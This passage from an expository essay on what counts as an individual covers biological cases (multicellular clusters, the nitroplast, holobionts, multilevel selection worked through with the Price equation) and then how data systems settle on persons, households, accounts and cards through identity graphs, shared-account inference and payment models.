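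The experimenters influenced which unit emerged by making survival depend on sinking quickly. A cluster sinks faster than a single cell, so the daily transfer favored clusters. But the experimenters didn't specify how clusters should hold together or reproduce.

A second kind of transition joins different species. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains UCYN-A, which turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. Biologists had classed UCYN-A as a bacterial endosymbiont, an organism living inside another. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) reclassified it as an early-stage organelle, a working part of the cell, and named it the nitroplast. It divides in step with the alga and imports proteins made from the alga's genes. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Beyond Endosymbiosis*, the researchers separated the two and found over 350 of the alga's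 proteins at higher levels inside UCYN-A than in the alga itself. Some of these proteins complete processes that UCYN-A can no longer complete alone.

*Living together* (2026), a review, accepts UCYN-A's new status as an organelle. Even so, whether UCYN-A is the alga's partner or a part of it remains a matter of degree. According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, each alga has exactly one UCYN-A and passes it on when it divides, but algae in the laboratory can lose it if researchers supply nitrogen. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* notes that the evidence for an organelle comes from only one of up to eight proposed lineages. UCYN-A's status changed in 2024 because researchers measured protein import, which biologists already treated as a mark of an organelle, and not because anything in the cell had changed.

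### Bodies and their microbes

Human microbes are much less tightly bound. In older accounts, including those of Godfrey-Smith and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bacteria greatly outnumber human cells, often by ten to one. In 2016 Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that a typical 70-kilogram man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio of 1.3 to one. Most of those human cells are red blood cells, which have no nucleus. Without them, bacteria again far outnumber human cells, but all the bacteria together weigh only about 200 grams. Neither cell counts nor weight can show whether the bacteria are parts of the person.

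A host together with its microbes is a *holobiont*, and their combined genes are its *hologenome*. Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg proposed in 2008 that natural selection acts on holobionts as units. *Reconstitution and Transmission of Gut Microbiomes and Their Genes between Generations* sets out the case in four steps: all animals and plants have microbes, these microbes often affect the holobiont's fitness, parents and offspring share them, and changes in the host's or the microbes' genes can produce variation. Microbial genes also change faster than the host's, which could help a holobiont adapt quickly.

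In 2012 Scott Gilbert, Jan Sapp and Alfred Tauber went further and argued that animals have never been individuals in the traditional sense. According to the summary in Gaian Systems, they argued that an animal can't be defined as an individual without its microbes, whether by anatomy, development, physiology, genetics or immunology. For instance, an animal's immune system develops through interaction with its microbes.

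Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, accept that microbes matter to their hosts but deny that this makes the pair a unit of selection. Microbes can live with a host for millions of years, and even help it, without having evolved to do so. Related hosts may have similar microbes just because they offer similar conditions. Moran and Sloan accept that selection sometimes acts on the whole community, but they don't think biologists should assume it does.

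In 2016 Angela Douglas and John Werren objected that a holobiont can evolve as a unit only if host and microbe lineages stay together over generations, which biologists call *partner fidelity*. Suppose a gut bacterium acquires a mutation that slows its own growth but helps its host have more young. Its descendants benefit if they live in those young, but if they scatter among unrelated hosts, they still grow more slowly while other bacteria move into the young. Fidelity has to be very high for a partnership to last. If 90% of offspring inherit their mother's strain, only 35% of family lines still have the original after ten generations, and 0.5% after fifty.

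Species differ widely in how reliably parents pass their microbes to their offspring. Aphids pass on the bacteria that let them live on plant sap, so an aphid and its bacteria reproduce together. Each generation of the Hawaiian bobtail squid acquires its glowing bacteria from the sea. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts the squid with its bacteria as an organism but not as an evolutionary individual. He treats humans in much the same way, because many of our microbes don't come from our parents.

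Defenders of the hologenome have answered this objection in different ways. *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right* argues that critics attack a straw man, because a hologenome is just all the genomes present in a holobiont at a given time, whether or not they evolved together. This definition answers the objection by claiming less, since if the squid's bacteria count however they arrived, having a hologenome is no evidence that selection acts on the whole. Yet Zilber-Rosenberg and Rosenberg claimed that selection does act on the whole, and *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years* repeats the claim. Theis (2018), in *Hologenomics*, treats it as a hypothesis and agrees that researchers need to test how faithfully the lineages stay together.

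Devanesan (2025), in *Are physiological individuals evolutionary individuals?*, tries to answer the objection using philosopher Ellen Clarke's work. Clarke holds that an evolutionary individual needs mechanisms that limit selection among its parts and others that maintain differences between wholes. An immune system does both by destroying abnormal cells and keeping one body's contents out of another. Devanesan concludes that everything an immune system accepts, including microbes, is part of something that can evolve as a unit. Offspring don't need to inherit the microbes, because they can inherit an immune system that accepts similar ones.

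But that inheritance passes through the host. A biologist who treated the squid as the evolving unit and the bacteria as part of its surroundings could make the same predictions about the squid's immune genes. Immune tolerance also doesn't stop bacteria in the gut from competing with one another. Devanesan doesn't say how strongly holobionts are individuals, so the argument would hold even if their individuality were weak.

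The edge of a holobiont can be as uncertain as its inheritance. *What is the hologenome concept of evolution?* gives the example of a whale. Microbes inside its body belong to the holobiont and those far away in the ocean don't, but others move back and forth between its skin and the water, and the water around a family of whales may be rich in microbes they share. A vet treating the whale for an infection has reason to include the skin microbes, while a biologist tracing its ancestry can ignore most of them. The philosopher John Dupré accepts more generally that what counts as an individual depends on one's purpose. On his view, a lichen can be counted as one individual, as two (the fungus and its photosynthetic partner), or as all three, and each of these really exists.

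### Dividing one change between two levels

Biologists who agree on the groups and count every offspring may still disagree over whether selection acted on the groups or on their members. Suppose there are two groups of ten, with eight cooperators in the first and two in the second, and the rest are defectors. Everyone leaves more offspring in a group with more cooperators. A defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring on average, where p is the proportion of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator in the same group leaves 0.4 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

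| | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.96 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 17.6 of 22.8 | 2 of 13.2 | 19.6 of 36 |
| Their share | 77.2% | 15.2% | 54.4% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, from 50% to 54.4%, because the first group leaves more offspring. Multiplying the average fitness, 36/20 = 1.8, by the rise of 0.0444 gives a total change of 0.08.

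An equation that George Price published in 1970 splits this total in two. *The Price Equation Program* explains that one term describes selection between groups and the other selection within them. With w for a group's average fitness, p for its share of cooperators, and bars for averages over the whole population,

w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp).

The covariance, Cov, measures the extent to which groups with more cooperators are fitter, and E is the average over groups. The groups' average fitnesses are 2.28 and 1.32, which are 0.48 above and below the mean fitness, and their shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and below the mean share. The between-group term is 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.144. Fitness times the change in p is −0.064 in each group, so the within-group term is also −0.064. The two terms add up to 0.08.

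*Contextual analysis* instead uses regression to estimate how each individual's fitness depends on its own type and, separately, on its group. In this example the regression fits exactly, with fitness equal to 1 + 2p − 0.4z, where z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The variance of p is 0.09, so the group effect contributes 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. The variance of z is 0.25, so the individual effect contributes −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.10. The total is again 0.08.

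The two methods differ by 0.036 because the first group has more members that lose fitness by cooperating. Price's equation subtracts that extra loss from the groups' share, while contextual analysis assigns it to individuals. Applying two other fitness rules to the same groups shows why biologists argue over which method is right.

| Fitness rule | Total | Price: between, within | Contextual: group, individual |
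|---|---|---|---|
| The original rule | 0.08 | 0.144, −0.064 | 0.18, −0.10 |
| Cooperators have 1.4 offspring and defectors 1, in any group | 0.10 | 0.036, 0.064 | 0, 0.10 |
| Cooperators have 0.4 fewer than defectors, but both groups have equal totals | −0.064 | 0, −0.064 | 0.036, −0.10 |

The second rule counts against the Price partition. Group membership has no effect on anyone's fitness, yet the partition assigns 0.036 to groups only because fitter individuals are concentrated in one of them. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* uses contextual analysis for this reason.

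The third rule is awkward for contextual analysis. The groups do equally well, so it seems odd to say that selection favours one over the other. The method still finds a group effect, because an individual does better among cooperators, who are easier to outcompete. A defender can say that the group really does affect its members, but a critic can answer that such an effect isn't selection between groups.

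*Beyond formal equivalence* (2026) argues that algebra can't settle this, since the right division depends on what caused the differences in fitness. For the original rule, contextual analysis is therefore better suited to measuring how much an individual gains from its neighbours, while the Price partition more directly measures how much the groups' unequal output changed the population. Neither figure shows that groups reproduce as groups. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* distinguishes this kind of selection, in which fitness is measured by counting individuals, from selection in which it is measured by counting new groups, as one would count new snowflake clusters.

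Both methods also require someone to specify the groups. Suppose an observer draws them wrongly, so that each contains half of the real first group (four cooperators and one defector) and half of the second (one cooperator and four defectors). Both false groups are half cooperators and have the same average fitness. The total is still 0.08, but the Price partition now places all of it within groups, and cooperators appear fitter than the defectors in the same group.

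The observer could discover the mistake by moving individuals between groups. According to *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, the members of an evolving population must affect one another's fitness, and the same test works for groups. Moving a cooperator from the real first group to the real second one would change how many offspring its old and new neighbours have, but relabelling it as a member of the other false group would not.

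## Accounts, devices and households as the units of data systems

A company with records from phones, cards and televisions has to work out from the records alone which ones belong together. It can't test a grouping by moving people between homes, as a biologist can by moving organisms between groups. The units it settles on are evidence of what it finds useful.

### Building an identity graph

An *identity graph* is a database that links the accounts, devices and addresses that probably belong to one person or household. Building one takes three steps.

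The first step is to collect exact links. If someone signs in to a shop on a phone and a laptop, the shop receives the same email address from both and can link them. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) calls such links deterministic, because one service passes an explicit identifier to another. Companies often exchange a *hash* of an email address, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. This hides little, because anyone who knows the method can hash an address they already have and look for a match.

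The second step adds probable links. Two devices that often share an internet address, visit the same places or go online at the same times may have the same owner. One method described in *User Identity Linkage on Social Networks* (2024) used only internet addresses and times online, and linked users' accounts with more than 85% accuracy even when the addresses changed.

The last step sorts the linked identifiers into groups. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation of Probabilistic Identity Data in Lookalike Modeling* (2019), the aim is to form small clusters that each probably belong to one person. *GraphTrack* (2022) assumes that nobody has more than K devices. It lists the K − 1 most similar devices for each device, and links two devices if each is on the other's list. It assigns a set of devices to one user if every device in the set is linked to every other.

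### Two people and three devices

Suppose Ana and Ben live together. Each has a phone, and they share a television, a home internet connection and a streaming account that Ana pays for.

| Data source | What it records | Unit it makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming account | One viewing history from all three devices | The couple |
| Home connection | The three devices and any guest's phone | The household, roughly |
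| Each phone | Its own movements and apps | Ana or Ben |
| Television | What is on, but not who is watching | The couple |
| Ana's card | Her purchases and the subscription | Ana |
| Postal address | Deliveries to the home | The household |

All three devices sign in to the streaming account, so a graph that treats the login, an exact link, as proof of identity will wrongly merge Ana and Ben into one person.

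The probable links don't settle the matter either. Suppose we measure similarity by the hours each week that two devices are online together at home. Ana's phone and the television share 20 hours, the two phones share 15, and Ben's phone and the television share 12. Every other device shares far fewer hours with these three. With K = 2, each device lists only its nearest neighbour. Ana's phone and the television list each other, while Ben's phone lists Ana's, which doesn't list it back. GraphTrack's rule would therefore assign the television to Ana and leave Ben with only his phone. With K = 3, all three devices link to one another, and the rule would assign them to a single user.

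The websites that the phones visit could help to separate them. One version of *GraphTrack* links two devices only if they are similar in both the addresses they use and the sites they visit. But the television belongs to both people, so any scheme that assigns each device to just one person will misclassify it. The household is the smallest unit that contains all three devices without dividing any device's use between units.

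### How often the links are right

*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) was one of the first careful tests of the commercial profiles that advertisers buy. It checked more than 90 audiences, such as people of a given age and sex, from 19 data brokers, and found that accuracy varied greatly. *Frontier Papers*, a set of notes on marketing research, adds that accuracy was lower for households with children, where several people may use one device. A follow-up, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), examined how accuracy and coverage vary with people's socio-economic status. Individuals can therefore be well-defined units in the data in one part of the population and hardly appear in another.

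More recent audits test whether the links are correct. In November 2025 CIMM, a media measurement coalition, published an audit by Truthset, a company that checks marketing data. Truthset compared nearly a billion internet-address records from six data providers with household records from two internet providers and a television distributor. On average, 13% of links from an internet address to a postal address were correct, as were 16% of links to an email address. The data providers agreed with one another 6.4% of the time. In an earlier audit, reported in MediaPost's *The Match Game*, 51% of links between email and postal addresses were correct, ranging from 32% to 69% by provider.

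Errors accumulate when an advertiser relies on several data links in a row. CIMM's *Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) combines the 51% figure with 43% accuracy for details such as age and income. It concludes that only about 21% of advertisements would reach the intended audience, even if every internet address were matched to the right home.

The internet providers in the audit knew which home had which IP address because they had assigned the addresses themselves, so these figures don't show that homes are hard to find in the data. Other companies have to infer the match, and addresses change. Companies whose customers pay for reach also have only a weak incentive to get household boundaries right. AdExchanger's *IP Address Match Rates Are A Joke And It's No Laughing Matter* reports that data providers often attach too many addresses to a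 household and keep using old data, because this lets them offer advertisers more matches. Truthset has its own interest in the results, since it sells accuracy checks.

### Telling apart the people behind one account

Most recommendation systems treat each account as one user, even when several people share it, as *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) points out. Some researchers have tried to distinguish the people sharing an account, in one case by assuming that different people watch at different times.

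Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, used only film ratings to separate people who share an account. They assumed that each person's ratings follow a simple rule based on the film's features. For example, let x be how frightening a film is, from 0 to 1. If Ana rates films at 5 − 4x stars and Ben at 1 + 4x, no single straight line fits their joint account well, but two lines fit it perfectly. The algorithm first assigns each film at random to one of two imaginary people. It then fits a rule to each person's films, reassigns every film to the person whose rule predicts its rating better, and repeats these two steps. It can't place a film with x = 0.5, because Ana and Ben would both give it three stars.

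Zhang and colleagues merged the ratings from each of 272 real two-person households into one account and set the algorithm to split each account between two users. It separated them better than chance in 41% of these households, compared with 88% of 300 artificial households made by pairing random Netflix users. People who live together may be harder to separate because they have similar tastes. But the artificial pairs also had an advantage, since their members had each rated at least 500 films and came from accounts that looked like one person's. The researchers also flagged 4,072 of 54,404 Netflix accounts with many ratings as probably used by more than one person, although the data couldn't confirm this.

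Estimating how many people use an account is harder still. Palma, McClean and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour*, analysed the viewing of 228 British Telecom customers. They grouped each customer's sessions by 17 features, such as session length and how often the viewer changed channel, and found an average of 4.87 profiles per household. When they condensed the features into four summary variables, the average rose to 9.16. They had no record of the true numbers, but the average British household has only about 2.4 people. Some households may really have more profiles than people, because a profile can represent a group. Ana and Ben could have one profile each and a third for when they watch together.

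*DisenReason* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of users vary from account to account. Its network summarises an account's history, extracts one hidden user from the summary, subtracts that user, and extracts the next. It stops when a new user is too similar to the last. The network is trained only to predict what the account will watch or buy next.

On one set of smart-television data, the network's top five suggestions included the next programme 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier method. Removing the subtraction step, which was meant to keep an account's users distinct, lowered the score only to 63.3%. The score fell to 55.1% when the network started from the last programme watched instead of a summary of the whole account. On two artificial datasets, several models that assume one user per account did better than every earlier shared-account method.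 Training a model to predict an account's next choice therefore seems to do little to make it represent separate people.

An account does not have to correspond to a household either. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), an interview study of shared streaming accounts, describes one account with at least nine users, some of whom had never met. When a member of another group left, the account's owner found a replacement online, and the group kept the same account while its membership changed.

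### What payment models learn to predict

Since 2025, banks and card companies have published *foundation models* of payments, large networks that learn from general records and can then be adapted to many tasks. Like language models, they learn from sequences, so their designers have to decide whose events go in one sequence.

| Model | Company | One sequence | Training rewards it for predicting |
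|---|---|---|---|
| TREASURE | Visa | One card | The next payment's details, and whether the current one is abnormal |
| TransactionGPT | Visa | One payment account | The account's next payments |
| PRAGMA | Revolut | One customer | Hidden parts of the customer's record |

The choice of unit partly reflects what each company can see. *SoK* (2026) explains that in a card payment, the shop sends the details to its own bank or payment processor, which forwards a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or refuses it. The network can follow a card number from shop to shop, but the customer's bank knows who holds the card and what else that customer does.

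Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, started with a table that listed payments from different cards together in chronological order. The data covered about six billion payments by 30 million people, or roughly 200 each. The researchers sorted the table by card because they wanted to model cardholders' behaviour, so they had decided which payments belonged together before training began.

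The researchers also decided which predictions mattered most. They weighted the training score heavily towards the flag for abnormal payments, and the finished model was 2.1 times as good as Visa's existing system at detecting these payments. When they gave every prediction equal weight, its detection score fell to 0.18 times that of the existing system, although it became slightly better at predicting the city of the next purchase. The model therefore learned quite different things from the same data and unit when its goal changed.

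*TransactionGPT* (2025) learns to generate an account's future payments, and improved anomaly detection by 22% over a Visa system. *CADENCE* (2026) forecasts a business's next transactions to help lenders judge its cash flow, and notes that Nubank and Featurespace have also trained models on consumers' payments.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained on 26 million customer records containing 24 billion events, including payments, trades and taps in Revolut's app. The model learns by filling in details, types of information and whole events that the researchers hid. It did better than Revolut's specialised models at six tasks, including credit scoring and fraud detection.

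PRAGMA failed at detecting money laundering, scoring 47.1% below Revolut's existing system. The existing system uses information that connects different customers, while PRAGMA reads each customer's record in isolation. Suppose ten customers each receive £900 and pass it on to the same account. Each record contains one ordinary payment in and one out, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at the records together. The useful unit for this task is the ring of accounts, which a model that reads one customer at a time can't find. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers tested PRAGMA with only a simple classifier on top and the existing system had plenty of training data.

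### A meter for each home

An electricity meter measures the energy that a whole home takes from the grid, so the unit in its data is the household. An observer who looks for smaller units in that data finds appliances first. In 1992 George Hart described how to identify them from sudden steps in a home's total power use.

Whether individual appliances can be identified from a household's electricity data depends on how often the meter takes readings. A two-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours. In readings taken every second, it shows up as a sharp step up and then down, but in a half-hourly reading it looks the same as a 200-watt appliance that was on for the whole half hour.

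Even coarse readings reveal something about the residents. In 2014 Christian Beckel and colleagues inferred characteristics of households and their dwellings from half-hourly data on 4,232 Irish homes, with more than 70% accuracy for many of the characteristics. Telling the residents apart is harder, because two people who each boil the kettle once leave the same record as one person who boils it twice.

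### Persons in phone, card and text records

Other records reveal much more about individuals than their format suggests. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of location data from 1.5 million phone users. Each point gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, but four points were enough to single out 95% of users. In 2015 they found that four purchases, described only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million card users.

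Picking one user out of 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits of information, so each of the four points has to supply only a little over five bits. Making the times and places less precise didn't do much to hide people's identities, because their routines remain distinctive.

This is strong evidence that an observer could pick out individual people, but the records already grouped the points by phone or card. De Montjoye's results show that one trace differs from all the others. This makes it feasible to join two traces of the same person, but joining them is a separate step. If Ana carries her phone when she shops, an observer could use a handful of purchases to match it to her card. Some of those purchases would have to come from days when she shops without Ben, because his phone would also match the ones they make together.

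Writing can link accounts too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can connect pseudonymous online accounts to one another or to real identities, at scale and more successfully than earlier methods. The earlier methods needed structured data, which often didn't exist. So people can be picked out even from text that no company has organised by person. But the researchers set out to identify people, so the result doesn't show that a language model with another task would keep track of who wrote what.

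### Sensors, revenue and law

A company may use a particular unit because of what its sensors record, what it gets paid for, or what the law requires. These reasons usually act together, but in some cases they can be distinguished.

A card network's unit is the card largely because of what its sensor records. Every payment comes with a card number, but not the numbers of the owner's other cards. An electricity supplier's choice of sensor, by contrast, depends on how it bills. It could in principle meter every room or socket, but it installs one meter per household because it sends each household one bill.

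Netflix shows the effect of revenue more clearly. In 2023 it began charging in many countries for viewers who live outside the account holder's household. It now uses internet addresses, device identifiers and account activity to work out which devices belong to the home. Much of this information would have been available before, but Netflix had reason to find the household's boundary once the price depended on it.

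Designers can also treat the household as a single unit without examining that choice. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) notes that they often assume household members are happy to share information, which can give whoever pays for an account access to everyone's data. Someone hiding from an abusive partner needs the system to treat the two of them separately, even if one bill covers both.

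Deposit insurance shows how law can make a bank count by person rather than by account. In the European Union it normally protects up to €100,000 per person at each bank, however many accounts that person has. Suppose Ana and Ben have €160,000 in a joint account and Ana has another €50,000 of her own at the same bank. The rules usually split the joint account equally, so Ana has €130,000, of which €100,000 is protected, and Ben has €80,000, all of it protected. The bank therefore has to divide the joint account between two people and add Ana's share to the money in her own account.

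Data protection law also gives rights to persons, but this has a limited effect on the choice of unit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them, but a company that can't tell whose data it has needn't collect more information to find out. California's privacy law covers information linked to a household as well as to a consumer. The EU's Digital Markets Act generally forbids the largest platforms to combine a person's data across their services without consent, which can keep that person's records separate.

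### Learners that could choose their own records

The payment models can't show that a learner would arrive at persons or cards unprompted. PRAGMA, for example, has a position in its input reserved for a summary of the user. The models do show how useful a given unit is for a given task, and PRAGMA's results suggest that a single customer is a good unit for credit scoring and a poor one for detecting money laundering.

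A learner with more freedom could be given every card's history and select which ones to use when predicting a payment. If it mostly used the same owner's other cards, it would be treating something like a person as its unit. If it used a partner's cards just as much, the unit would be better described as a household. It might also use the cards of colleagues who get paid on the same day, and so identify the employer as a unit.

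If such a learner did settle on persons, institutions might be the reason. Employers pay wages to individuals and courts freeze individuals' assets, so payment records would reflect legal persons even if bodies had no effect on them. But bodies also affect these records, because one owner can't use two cards in shops in Leeds and Lisbon within the same minute, whereas a couple can. If the learner gave such a pair of payments a very low probability when one person owned both cards, but not when each partner in a couple owned one, it would have learned a limit that comes from having one body. Online payments have no such limit, and people sometimes lend their cards, so the evidence would have to come from many purchases in shops.
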